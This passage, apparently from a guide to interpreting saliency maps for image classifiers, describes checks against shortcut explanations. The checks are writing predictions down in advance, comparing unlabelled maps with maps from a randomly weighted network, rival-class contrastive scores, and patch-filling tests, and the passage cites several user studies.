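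Before opening the map, the reader can write down what it should show if the classifier works properly and if it uses a shortcut. If the two descriptions are the same, the map cannot help tell which is true, and there is little point in looking. Writing down only the expected result would make confirmation more likely.

The evidence for this is indirect and weak. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a suggestion that people commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. In the underlying study by Xu and colleagues, half of the participants did so. Their final accuracy differed from the others' by 0.5 percentage points among lay people and 2 points among physicians, and neither difference was significant. The share of lay people who agreed with all of the AI's mistakes was 8.4 points higher when its answer came first, but this difference was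 not significant either. Each person saw only two mistakes, so someone could look deferential by chance. The study also concerned diagnoses, not beliefs about what a model uses.

**Mix in maps from a scrambled model.** A colleague makes two maps of each image for the same class, one from the trained network and one from a copy with random weights, and removes the labels. The reader picks the one that better explains the prediction. With ten images, someone who is guessing will pick the trained network's map nine or more times with a probability of only

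$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 1.1\%$$

A reader who cannot tell a classifier's heatmap from a scrambled network's when both are unlabelled has no good basis for drawing conclusions from either. Telling them apart proves less, because a scrambled network often produces an obvious haze. A map from a network trained to use a different cue is a harder comparison. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues needed control maps that ignored the classifier to show how much of the benefit came from real explanations. No study described here has tested whether comparing unlabelled maps in this way makes individual readers more careful.

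**Look at the map for the rival class.** If both classes' maps mark the same area, as they may for a husky and a malamute, that area does not explain the choice between them. Elisha and colleagues propose a way to check a map that is supposed to explain such a choice. Let $B$ be the predicted class and $A$ the rival, and black out the highest-scoring share $\alpha$ of the pixels, from 10% to 90%. The contrastive score is the area under the curve of

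$$P_A(x_\alpha) - P_B(x_\alpha)$$

Suppose a map marks the fixed roof as the reason a classifier chose "sports car" over "convertible". If blacking out the roof lowers the probability of "sports car" from 0.7 to 0.3 and raises that of "convertible" from 0.2 to 0.5, the probability of "convertible" minus that of "sports car" rises from −0.5 to +0.2, which supports the map. As in any removal test, the black pixels can themselves act as evidence for a class, although Elisha and colleagues report similar trends with other fills.

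In *HIVE*, comparing four rival maps did not help people identify the right bird when the classifier was wrong. Rival maps can correct a false belief about why the network preferred one class, but they cannot replace checking whether that class is correct.

The safeguard with the best record is to state what would count against a reading of the map, because this leads to a test that does not depend on the reader's judgment. If a map marks a shadow in the lung, for example, the reader might agree that the shadow was not the reason for the pneumonia score if filling it in lowers the score no more than filling in most other patches of the same size. DeGrave and colleagues made this kind of comparison between their edits and 1,000 random patches.

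Being suspicious of a classifier may not be enough without a test. When Adebayo and colleagues warned people about possible shortcuts, SmoothGrad users did not rate the faulty network any lower. A reader who cannot run the classifier can still write down an image edit and the result that would change their mind, then ask the developer to try it.
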